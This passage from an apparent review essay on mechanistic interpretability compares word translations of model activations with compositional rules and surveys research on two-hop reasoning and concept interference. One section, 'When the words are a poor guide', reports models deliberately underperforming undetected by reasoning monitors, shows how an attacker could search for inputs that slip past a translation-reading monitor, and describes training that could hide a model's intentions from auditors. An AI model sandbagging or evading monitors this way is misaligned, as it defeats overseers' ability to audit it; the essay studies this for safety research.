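A rule such as McCoy and colleagues' role-binding formula builds the activation from a vector for each word and a vector for each role. The auditor could use it to predict the activation for a sentence in which the client asks the contractor to hide the error from the assistant. The rule is useful because it covers many sentences at once. A single prediction adds little, since anyone who has the model can run the sentence through it. With a hundred possible people, there are 970,200 ways to fill the three positions. If the formula holds for all of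 them, a monitor can use a single unbinding vector to read out who is hiding the error in each sentence and check whether it is the assistant. Someone working from translations would have to translate each case, or trust that the untested ones are similar.

But a rule without labels is no use to an auditor either. It might predict that vector 12 will occupy role 3, and the auditor would have no reason for concern without knowing that vector 12 represents the assistant and role 3 represents hiding things.

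The autoencoder's second half, the reconstructor, is also a rule of a sort, because it turns any English description into an activation, including descriptions of combinations that were not in its training data. If its predictions for new combinations were accurate, it would do the same job as the formula. But people can inspect the formula, whereas the reconstructor's rule for combining parts is spread over the weights of another language model, so the only way to find out where it fails is to test it on examples.

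*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a similar division in the history of the field. As networks grew, researchers asked why a model had made a particular decision. Once models could generalise more widely, other researchers asked how a model solves a whole class of problems. They hypothesised that models generalise by using the same computation in many cases. Translation is better suited to explaining a particular decision, and a rule of composition would describe some of the shared computation.

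Giving a model explicit concepts doesn't give it a rule for combining them. Shani wants developers to design concepts into language models instead of looking for them after training. One precedent is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then bases its decision on them. But Shani points out that nothing guarantees these concepts interact through reusable rules rather than learned associations. A bird classifier of this kind could have perfectly labelled units for "red" and "wing" and still have learned each combination of color and body part separately.

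### Order that a reader can't see

McCoy and colleagues use pairs of letters to illustrate how an activation can have structure that people don't notice. Let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and represent each pair by its two numbers in order, so that CA is [3, 1]. Anyone can read this code. Now stretch, rotate and shift the space, for instance by replacing every [p, q] with

[2p − q + 3, p + q − 4].

CA becomes [8, 0], AA becomes [4, −2] and AB becomes [3, −1]. Few people would guess that these numbers represent letters, but the arrangement is as regular as before. Changing the second letter from A to B always adds [−1, 1], so someone who has seen only these three pairs can predict that CB will be [7, 1].

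The next layer can easily undo the change. A neuron that adds the two entries, adds 1 and divides by 3 outputs 3 for both CA and CB, where 3 means that C is in first place. Neurons already compute weighted sums, so the network needs no extra computation to use the unreadable version.

The illustration shows that an activation can look like noise to a person and still be orderly. It is weaker as an argument against translation, because the numbers encode an ordinary pair of letters. A translator trained on enough examples would learn to undo the stretching and output "C, then A". Its output would leave out that replacing A with B in second place has the same effect whatever the first letter is, which one can find only by comparing several activations.

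### When the words are a poor guide

The translations discussed so far have been correct. But *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that both the text a model outputs and the linguistic features researchers extract from inside it can be unreliable guides to its internal computation. Training a model to produce natural language doesn't ensure that the language describes how the model produced it.

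There is evidence for both parts of the claim. For outputs, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites experiments in which models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their written reasoning. The monitor failed to detect 16 to 36 per cent of the attempts that lowered the score. For extracted features, the automatic labels for Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron and for many of T-Tech's counting features failed to describe what the neuron and those features did.

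An occasional mismatch matters more in security than in ordinary science, because an attacker can search for it. Suppose a monitor reads translations and misses one harmful request in a hundred because the translation looks innocent. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one past the monitor. The monitor would also catch about 495, which should get the attacker banned, but someone with a private copy of the model could practise unnoticed and send only the request that works. A rule of composition doesn't automatically prevent this, since an attacker could also search for inputs on which the model departs from the rule.

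Developers could also make the mismatch worse by rewarding a model for activations whose translations look harmless. Dubach worries in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that this would teach the model to satisfy the reader, which would make the translations less useful for audits. The training could remove a bad intention or move it somewhere the translator doesn't cover, and the translations would look more harmless in either case.

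A model's own words can be the best evidence an auditor has, even when they describe its computation poorly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also describes AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Well-organised questioning of these models worked better than tools that read their internals, including tools that answer questions about activations in words. This may be because the hidden behaviors show up in conversation if one asks enough questions. A motive that appears only under rare conditions would be harder to find by questioning.

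### Concepts that have no human name

A translation into human categories can also fail because no existing human concept matches what the model represents. Sharkey and colleagues argue in a review that researchers have to reverse-engineer networks because AI systems and people use different representations. They contrast this with concept-based interpretability, which starts from concepts that people have proposed and looks for the matching components. This search can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. Jack Lindsey and Neel Nanda co-wrote the review, though not every co-author necessarily agrees with all of it, and their teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved away from trying to take networks apart completely.

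The review bases its argument partly on differences in performance. A model one-hundredth the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token of a text better than people do, and other networks predict the structure of proteins from their sequences, which people can't do at all. This is only indirect evidence about concepts, because a system can outperform people using familiar ones, as a calculator does with arithmetic. The small model may simply keep better track of how often words occur together.

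Its examples from image recognition are more direct. Some networks recognise elephants more by their texture than by their shape. Others identify a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. The label "fish" would pass a test on similar photographs, where fish and fingers appear together, but it would wrongly predict the network's response to a hand without a fish or a fish in open water. "Fish or fingers" is a better label and still uses ordinary words.

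Sharkey and colleagues also cite one of the small networks that learned to do clock arithmetic using rotations around circles. People would add and carry, and researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. Nobody would have found it by searching for the steps that people use, but researchers could describe it in existing mathematics once they had found it. The example supports open-ended investigation, but it gives no reason to think that what we find will be beyond human description.

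John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed inventing new words as a remedy in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines, whose concepts differ. A useful new word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. To demonstrate the idea, they added new words to a language model and trained only the vectors for those words. One word controlled the length of answers and another made them more varied.

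Both are human concepts taught to a machine. Teaching a machine's concepts to people is harder, but new words have an advantage over numbered features because people can use them in sentences. If a model responds correctly to the new word after "not" or "slightly" without training on those phrases, that is evidence that the concept combines with others by a general rule. If the model needs separate training for every phrase, the new word is only a label.

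Lisa Schut and colleagues tried the harder direction, teaching people a machine's concepts, with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games. They extracted vectors for concepts from the network, looked for concepts that weren't already in human play, and chose board positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions for the same concepts.

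Four players are too few to measure the effect well, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the study suggests that people can learn a machine concept from examples even if it has no name. This would be less useful to a safety team than to a grandmaster, who can use an intuition without explaining it. An auditor who has learned to sense when a model is scheming must still persuade other people.

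### Whether explanations must end in human terms

Defenders of translation can reply that an explanation has to end in terms someone understands. Replacing one incomprehensible vector with a rule relating a thousand others wouldn't help anyone understand the model. Regulators, courts and company boards also have to act on the findings, which they can't do if the findings are presented only as a matrix of numbers.

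This is correct about where explanations should end, but it leaves open how much of an explanation has to be in words. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms, for example to predict its behavior on arbitrary inputs. A rule could pass that test even if some of its variables have no names. People would need to understand the rule's predictions, for instance that the model will conceal errors from clients but not from its developers, and have grounds for trusting the rule. Engineers routinely rely on calculations of this kind. Taken alone, however, the definition is too broad, because a second black box that predicts the first could count as understanding.

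Milco, in *initial thoughts on mechanistic interpretability*, connects the prospects of interpretability with philosophers' decades-old debate over whether there could be languages that can't be translated into each other. Donald Davidson argued against the idea. If people could translate nothing that a creature said, he argued, they would have no reason to think it was speaking a language, and they can make sense of a partial failure only if they can translate much of the rest. Language models learn from human text, and many translations of their internals pass tests, so a complete failure is unlikely for them too. Partial failures, which are what worry auditors, remain possible. Davidson's argument also applies less well to activations than to speech, because a vector can carry information that later layers use without being a statement in any language.

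W. V. O. Quine's version of the problem is closer to the difference between labels and rules. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears the unknown word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit goes by. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since the two are always present together. The linguist can't settle this by collecting translations of whole sentences, and there are too many sentences to collect anyway. A usable translation manual has to divide sentences into words and give rules for combining them. Quine argued that different manuals could do this in incompatible ways and all fit everything the speakers do.

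Researchers studying networks are better placed than Quine's linguist because they can edit a network's internal states and observe what changes. This rules out many wrong translation manuals, but not every rival. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit doesn't show which binding scheme a network uses. A safety team may be able to accept this uncertainty if the remaining manuals give the same predictions about the cases it cares about.

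Defenders of translation can add that structural accounts depend on human categories too, since Zhang and McCoy start by choosing the fillers and roles. This makes role binding a concept-based method in Sharkey and colleagues' terms.

The reply is right, and it shows that two choices are separate. We can describe single activations or state how parts combine, and in either case we can use human categories or categories found in the network. McCoy and colleagues state a rule in human categories. An unnamed sparse autoencoder feature is a category found in the network, without a rule. Shani notes that both sources of categories have drawbacks. Concepts from outside can improve interpretability but may erase distinctions the model would otherwise draw, while concepts the model develops by itself may not match any that people have. A rule in human terms can therefore miss some of the same things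 as a translation. Its advantage is that it makes predictions about new combinations, and a failed prediction can expose a badly chosen category.

Even an accurate description of content can leave out how the model arrived at it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the cognition of language models isn't best reduced to a single type of mechanism, such as retrieving memorised pieces of training text. If a translation reads "the answer is 56" after the question 7 × 8, it is correct whether the model remembered the product or calculated it. An auditor judging whether the model can also multiply 7,312 by 8,645 needs to know which it did.

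### A test for losses that matter

The best defence of translation is that researchers can check it. If a reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description alone, the description must have captured much of what was there. Most other methods of explanation lack such a check. But reconstruction is usually scored by the fraction of variance explained, which gives the most weight to the parts of the activation that vary most, and these may not be the most important.

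Suppose the first entry of an activation is 10 or −10, depending on the topic, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the model will report an error it has found. All four combinations are equally common. A translation that captures only the topic explains about 99 per cent of the variance but leaves out whether the model will report the error. A later neuron can still read the second entry, because a large weight makes up for a small signal. The real autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, so they could have missed information like this, although the unexplained variance may also be information that no later layer uses.

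A wrong description can also score well. "The assistant is hiding an error from the client" and "the client is hiding an error from the assistant" use nearly the same words. If the reconstructor turns them into nearly the same activation, a good reconstruction doesn't show which is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore scores a monitor against contrary accounts that are equally specific, to separate identification from discrimination. Without equal specificity, a detailed false account could beat a vague true one just by mentioning more of the topic.

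To show that a translation loses something that affects behavior, researchers could exchange what it leaves over. Any activation is the sum of its reconstruction and a remainder:

h = ĥ + r.

They would look for two runs, A and B, whose translations a careful reader can't tell apart, although the model reports an error in A and keeps quiet in B. Then they would replace A's activation with

ĥ_A + r_B,

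which keeps everything the translation captured in A and takes the remainder from B. It would be best to do this at every token, since GPT-OSS at least spreads information about structure over several. If the model now keeps quiet, the remainder contained information about reporting that the translation had omitted.

The experiment needs controls to rule out the possibility that the exchange merely disrupted the model. The model should still report the error when the remainder is replaced with one from another run in which it reports the error, or with a random vector of the same length. The researchers should also translate the edited activation several times to check that the change in behavior doesn't show up in the description. Measuring behavior also avoids a problem with testing whether translations match a model's beliefs. According to work cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural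 Language Autoencoders*, many models trained as known examples of deception don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so the beliefs researchers attribute to them may be wrong.

A positive result could have several explanations. If longer descriptions recovered the missing information, the translator had only been too brief, and if a newly trained word did, the vocabulary had been too small. The strongest support for the structural view would be a rule of composition, fitted on other sentences, that predicts the remainders and their effect on behavior. If exchanges had no more effect than the controls across many behaviors and layers, the translation would have kept what mattered in those cases, and the objection that it leaves something out would be weak there.

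## Whether models combine concepts by general rules

A rule for how concepts combine is useful to an auditor only if the model follows it. Sceptics suspect that language models instead use many shortcuts, each of which works for cases that were common in training. Enough shortcuts could look like a general rule until someone tries an unusual combination.

The dispute involves three claims. Behavior is systematic if a model handles new combinations of familiar parts as well as it handles old ones. Representations are systematic if the vectors for different combinations are related in a regular way, which McCoy and colleagues tested by withholding words from roles. The third claim is that a single mechanism accounts for both by building those vectors and using them to answer questions about many combinations. Systematic behavior alone doesn't establish the third claim, since a lookup table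 of every sum below a million gives systematic answers without adding. Even a model with perfectly regular vectors will answer wrongly if its later layers use them poorly.

### From SCAN to two-hop questions

The classic behavioral test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A network learns to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes two steps. In one version, the network sees many combinations of other verbs in training but sees "jump" only by itself, and is then tested on commands like "jump twice". Anyone who understands "twice" could do this, but Lake and Baroni's networks nearly always failed. Networks trained from scratch also did poorly on similar benchmarks, as Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. But by 2020 a pretrained language model could match or beat designs made specially for SCAN,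 so the early failures are weak evidence about pretrained models.

Pretraining also makes it hard to check which combinations a model has already seen. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tried to separate knowing facts from combining them by testing the GPT-3 models on two-hop questions. They measured the compositionality gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it knows both facts. If a model knows who wrote each of 100 books and when each writer was born, but can give the writer's birth year directly from the title for only 60 of them, its gap is 40 per cent. Press and colleagues found a consistent gap.

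Nouha Dziri and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models fail in this way because they rely on pieces of calculations seen in training instead of applying a general rule. On tasks such as multiplying long numbers, models tended to succeed when the training data contained matching fragments of the calculation, and their accuracy dropped steeply as problems grew. The drop alone isn't evidence against a general rule, because a system that applied the right rule but made errors on 1 per cent of steps would complete a hundred-step problem correctly only 37 per cent of the time. The link to familiar fragments is better evidence that models don't use a general rule, because someone who knows how to multiply doesn't need to have seen parts of the problem before.

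### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) extends this suspicion from models' behavior to their representations. The researchers hypothesize that ordinary training tends to fracture a concept into disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts, and to entangle those pieces with those of unrelated concepts. They compare the result to badly written software that repeats the same code in many files with small differences. In their ideal, a model has one function for each ability and reuses it everywhere.

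Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network produced each image by taking in a pixel's position and outputting its color. The researchers trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. It had the same layout as the first (after a conversion that left the computation unchanged) but started from random weights. Because the networks' only inputs are pixel positions, the researchers could show everything a neuron does as a picture.

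The two networks produce identical-looking skulls in different ways. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the networks differ because of the order in which they learned. The bred network's ancestors produced symmetric images long before they produced skulls, while the trained network was trained on the final image from the start. Similarly, a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop separate arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use.

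The comparison proves that a network can give the correct output for every possible input without having orderly internal representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the point in terms of interventions, noting that two representations can be equivalent to an observer and still respond differently when someone changes them. But the skull is a poor guide to what training favours in a language model. The skull network was trained on every pixel, so it never had to generalise, and learning each half separately was no disadvantage. A language model is trained on only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a mechanism it can reuse lowers its loss on the rest.

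The examples from language models also provide less evidence. GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten. GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen places in a sequence but not the words at chosen places in a sentence. Each test consisted of three trials. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 no longer makes the counting error, but add that the fracture might remain, hidden by training data that covers more cases. They may be right, but then neither the error nor its disappearance can settle whether the fracture remains, and researchers have to examine the model's internals.

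Evidence from inside models is mixed. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses its ordinary addition to work out months, although the hypothesis would suggest a separate method for calendars. Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main job counts against entanglement but not against fracture, because two neurons with clear jobs could still do the same job in different contexts. As evidence for the hypothesis, Kumar and colleagues cite a study which found that a transformer trained on Othello uses many narrow rules to update the board. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

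### Eighteen tasks with an intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer directly. They used 18 tasks of the form y = g(f(x)), where the result of f is the input to g. Nine tasks are about facts, such as the birth year of a book's author or the capital of the country that contains a park. Three involve translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish, German or French, and four involve arithmetic, such as adding 100 and doubling the result. In one of the other two, the model has to remove a word's last letter and reverse the rest. In the other, it has to rotate a color's hue and name the new color. Each prompt contains ten worked examples and no instructions, so the model has to infer the task from pairs such as "bogus" and "auténtico".

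A small Llama 3 model (3 billion parameters) got between 20 and 100 per cent of the combined questions wrong, depending on the task, even when it could do every step. Across tasks, how often it could do the steps didn't predict how often it could combine them. The researchers then compared more models on four of the tasks:

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
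| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

Increasing model size narrowed the gap less and less, and Llama 3 didn't improve at all between 70 and 405 billion parameters. But part of the gap may arise because the models had to guess the task. When the researchers added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it.

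The researchers used the logit lens to see how the model reaches its correct answers. This technique applies the model's final step to an activation from a middle layer, as if the model had to produce its next token there. A token's score is 1 divided by its rank among all tokens, so "authentic" scores 1 if it ranks first at some layer and 1/10 if it ranks tenth. The researchers recorded the best score at each layer over the tokens of the question, and used the highest score of any intermediate answer to measure how compositional the processing was.

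On the antonym tasks, the model computes f(x) before g(f(x)). For "bogus", the signal for "authentic" rises in the middle layers, followed by the signal for "auténtico". On the task that asks for the birth year of a film's director, the year appears without any detectable trace of the director. Even tasks of the same form can differ, since adding 10 and doubling left different traces from adding 100 and doubling. Most individual cases were clear-cut, with 82 per cent scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for traces of the intermediate result. The model reached correct answers both with and without a detectable intermediate result, and a task's score was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on it (r² = 0.22).

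The best predictor of the route was how well a single shift could map the model's input vectors to its output vectors. For each task, the researchers found the vector t that, when added to the input vectors, brought them closest to the output vectors of the answers. If the inputs are [1, 0] and [0, 1] and the answers are [3, 1] and [2, 2], then t = [2, 1] fits both exactly. The better such a shift worked on new examples, the more the model tended to go directly from x to the answer rather than through the intermediate answer. The relationship was strong in the small Llama model (r² = 0.65), and r² averaged 0.66 over the five models tested.

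Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that pretraining turns some combined functions into primitives, which the model can apply in one step, and that the model computes the rest by composition. On this account, "film to director's birth year" is rather like an idiom, which is learned as a whole. The evidence is suggestive, but the correlation for the small Llama rests on twelve tasks, because the model had fewer than ten usable successes on each of the other six. The measure of fit may also be flawed. If the answers to a task all have similar vectors, as birth years might, one shift will land near all of them whether or not it links the right year to the right film. A useful control would be to pair each film with another director's birth year and check whether the fit gets worse.

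A missing trace could also mean that the logit lens can't decode an intermediate answer that is present. With another decoding method, the correlation with geometry fell to 0.30. The researchers therefore moved activations between tasks that share f, such as from "opposite in German" for one word to "opposite in Spanish" for another. On the antonym tasks, this largely removed the original answer and made the Spanish opposite of the first word more likely, as expected if the activation carried an intermediate answer that later layers then translated. The effects were smaller on tasks about products and companies, and the arithmetic tasks gave no clear sign of a transferable intermediate answer.

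These results show that the model has a composed route, but not that it uses this route for combinations that weren't in its training data. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the composed route to generalise better, but say they didn't test this.

### Facts learned in separate documents

A cleaner test uses facts that nobody has put together before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the separate facts. For 450 sets, they also trained the models on a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to combine two facts. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 sets.

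The models had learned the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The order in which the facts are stored can't fully explain this failure. Activations pass through the layers only once, so the fact about Russ has to be stored in an earlier layer than the fact about Hay, but random storage would put them in the right order about half the time. Training different layers on different facts to force the right order didn't help, and neither did training a middle layer to represent the bridge, the entity that connects the two facts (here, Hay).

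The models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked about Scala's creator or release year. Across 17 such sets, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, far above chance. No document could have contained those answers, so the model must have combined the facts, although it did so for less than a third of the questions where one would expect it to know both.

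Balesni and colleagues guessed that the bridge has to serve two purposes. Training on the first fact teaches the model to output "Hay", but the second lookup needs Hay as an input, and a representation suited to one purpose may not suit the other. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports this. When a model learns by fine-tuning that someone has become a citizen of a new country, the change takes effect near the output, where it affects which word the model produces. The second lookup reads the country from the middle layers onward, where the old country is still represented. Copying the model's own representation of the new country into those layers largely restored the second step. With LEGIBLE, a training method based on this finding, models combined newly learned facts more often than facts they already knew. The method also worked on Balesni and colleagues' benchmark.

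The complete failure on invented facts was therefore partly due to how fine-tuning stores them. The second lookup is general enough to work with a new country supplied in the right form. This favours a shared mechanism, but it also gives the sceptics some support, because the model can store a fact in a form that lets it repeat the fact but not reason with it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation of systematicity rules out this kind of inconsistency.

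Other researchers have tried to solve the problem by changing the network. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so each stored fact is available at every step. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), looped transformers combined facts in new ways and followed longer chains than those in training, while ordinary transformers struggled with both. Too many loops made the answers worse. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found the same mismatch that Balesni and colleagues had suspected. After the first loop, the bridge was often readable, but its vector differed from the one the next loop had been trained to process. Replacing that vector with the bridge's ordinary word vector nearly closed the gap between familiar and new combinations.

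How a network is trained also matters. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested networks on two-hop questions whose bridges appeared in no two-hop training example. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, a standard transformer, a looped one and the DiscoLoop design answered almost none of these questions. Zhang and Chen then designed three versions of a looped network that passes on the bridge as a word vector. Two of them were almost perfect when trained only to predict answers. When they were trained on every token, their accuracy rose and then declined, although they could still recall both facts. Ordinary training can thus move a network away from a general rule even when the network has all it needs for one. However, these networks learned from an artificial corpus, so the results may not apply to models trained on internet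 text.

### What the newest models do

Results for small models understate what large ones can do. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably beat guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing, but adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of this advantage.

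By early 2026, much larger models could do harder versions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports tests in which models had to immediately answer questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The questions link unrelated facts, so the answers are unlikely to be in any document, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. On three-hop questions, they got 3.9, 7 and 34 per cent, and on four-hop questions every model was at or near chance. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, and although the test marked answers with visible reasoning as wrong, some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

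The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini depended on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The filler adds no information but gives the model more tokens at which to compute, and it raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 per cent. When the prompt contained a table of the facts for each step and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly. Its main difficulty with natural facts therefore seems to be retrieving them in sequence rather than chaining steps. Newer models are probably even better, judging by Lindsey's report on Claude Mythos 5.2.

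This progress is hard to explain by memorised pairs of facts, and it weakens the claim that models can't compose facts. But a model with a fully general rule would combine any facts it knew, and Gemini still missed two-fifths of the two-hop questions. It may not have known the facts needed for some of them, and some answers may have been marked wrong only because they included visible reasoning.

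Models do far more when they can write out their reasoning. Their recent work includes formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, which they couldn't have produced by looking up familiar combinations. Writing also avoids the bridge problem, because the model writes down each intermediate result and then reads it as ordinary input. Its behavior can therefore be highly systematic over many steps even if a single pass through its layers isn't.

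The best recent evidence for the sceptics comes from easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families of four, and according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout of an original question. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to solve whole families, answering consistently correctly across repeated tries and all the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 per cent, and the weakest model that Kelly and colleagues highlight scored 18.6 per cent.

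This result could come from a collection of shortcuts that fails when a detail changes, or from a general rule applied with occasional slips, because requiring many correct answers in a row lowers any score below 100 per cent. If each answer had an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a model would get four in a row right 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row 61 per cent of the time. Random slips should be as common when the same prompt is repeated as when a variant replaces it, whereas a model without a general rule should succeed every time on one variant and fail every time on another.

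Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and a model that misreads a sign may still correctly combine the letters and colors it thinks it sees. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores are lower than they would be for a random sample of easy questions. Even so, the scores are a reason not to infer a general ability from one correct answer. On simple tasks, the best models' behavior seems highly but not perfectly systematic.

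### Several mechanisms in one model

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that one model can use shortcuts and rules in parallel, so it may be a mistake to ask which of the two a model has. Balesni and colleagues cite an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced true two-hop circuits alongside shortcuts. Another example is how the same model adds 36 and 59. It relies partly on a rough estimate that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. That estimate can't produce 95, so the model must also use a more exact method.

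The balance can also change during training. Some small networks suddenly get better at new examples long after they have memorised their training data, a change called grokking. The network usually becomes simpler at the same time, as if it had replaced a list of cases with a compact method. Researchers don't know whether large models go through many such changes, but grokking shows that gradient descent doesn't always stop at shortcuts.

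Othello illustrates why finding regular representations isn't enough to tell us how a model computes them. Lee and colleagues found a regular structure in OthelloGPT's vectors for the board, but a study cited by Kumar and colleagues found that the model updates the board using many narrow rules. If both are right, the model represents its results in a common format but has no common procedure for computing them. Someone could use the format to read positions that are new to the model and still be unable to predict which positions it will get wrong.

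Conversely, a general lookup can fail to produce the right answer, as it did in the two-hop experiments because it received the intermediate answer in the wrong format. McCoy and colleagues' withheld-word tests give evidence that representations are regular, and Humanity's First Exam measures behavior, but neither shows which computation produced an answer. A test of all three claims would use combinations known to be absent from the training data, predict the vector for the intermediate answer from other combinations, and insert it into the model. If the final answer then changed as predicted, one mechanism would account for both the regular vectors and the correct behavior. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* comes closest to this test, but it copied the vector for the new country from the model instead of predicting it from a rule.

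## Whether structure predicts failures on untested combinations

A developer who can't test every combination of concepts would like to predict which ones a model will get wrong. Labels are little help, because a model that represents both "capital of Spain" and "Dutch" may still fail to name the capital when the question is in Dutch. Lu and colleagues tried to predict such failures from the angles between concept vectors, without running the model on the combined questions. Their method, Adversarial Concept Search, is the most direct test so far of whether structural knowledge helps developers in ways that labels don't.

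### Why a small angle should cause errors

Suppose an activation contains two concepts plus some random noise. Let the concepts' directions be a₁ = [1, 0] and a₂ = [c, √(1 − c²)], which both have length 1 and have a cosine of c. To read the first concept without interference from the second, a later layer can use the vector

u = [1, −c/√(1 − c²)],

whose dot product is 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂. Without noise, this works even at very small angles. With noise, the error in the reading is proportional to the length of u, which is 1/√(1 − c²). That is 1.005 for a cosine of 0.1, 1.4 for 0.7 and about 7 for 0.99.

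A real model may also read its concepts less well than this. Lu and colleagues note that compressed sensing guarantees that a good way to read overlapping features exists, but not that a network has learned it. If a later layer used a₁ as its reading vector, the second concept would add c times its own strength to the result, so the error would be seven times larger at c = 0.7 than at c = 0.1. Lu and colleagues also prove a bound for the case where every reading vector is slightly off. For two concepts, the extra error it allows is proportional to √(1 + c), which rises only from 1.05 to 1.30 over the same range. Smaller angles are worse in all three calculations, but the size of the effect differs greatly.

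Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, reach a similar conclusion for a setting without noise. They ask what a model's vectors must look like if a linear classifier trained on some combinations is to work on all the others, with the same confidence whichever combinations it was trained on. For concepts with two values each and a standard training method, they prove that each vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and that changing one concept must move the vector at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other.

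The right angle matters even when the vectors add up perfectly. For example, a model might represent a blue square as [0, 0], a red square as [2, 0], a blue circle as [1.4, 1.4] and a red circle as [3.4, 1.4]. The color and shape directions are then only 45 degrees apart. A color classifier trained on the two squares and the red circle places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each color, where the first entry is 1. It therefore misclassifies the unseen blue circle as red. If changing a square to a circle added [0, 1.4] instead, the directions would be at right angles and the same boundary would classify the blue circle correctly.

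### The interference score

Lu and colleagues' score for a combination C is

CI(C) = max_i (1/|S|) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|,

where S is the set of directions that represent the concepts in C, and |S| is their number. For each direction, one adds up its overlaps with the others and divides by |S|. The largest result is the compositional interference. Two concepts with a cosine of 0.1 score 0.05, and two with a cosine of 0.7 score 0.35. For three concepts with cosines of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the worst-placed concept has overlaps of 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 1/3.

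The sum leaves out each concept's overlap with itself, which is always 1, although the mathematical bound behind the formula includes it. Including it would raise the two pairs' scores to 0.55 and 0.85 without changing their order. It would matter when comparing combinations of different sizes, because it would add more to the scores of smaller ones. The present formula tends to give larger combinations higher scores. If every cosine is 0.3, a pair scores 0.15 and a set of six concepts scores 0.25, so a test has to rule out that the score merely picks out larger combinations.

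### Small transformers on SCAN

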